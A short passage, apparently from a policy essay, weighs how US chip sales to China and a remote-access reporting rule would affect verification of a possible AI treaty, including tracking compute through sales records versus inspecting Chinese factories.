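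Selling chips to China also has a drawback for verifying a treaty. Chips already in China would keep working if the treaty broke down, while the US can still offer chips it has withheld as an incentive. But if China relies entirely on Huawei, American sales records can't be used to track its new computing power, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. Licensed sales were too small to make much difference either way. The remote-access rule may help more, because it requires suppliers to find out who uses large clusters abroad. That information goes to the US government, though, and China would have little reason to trust it.
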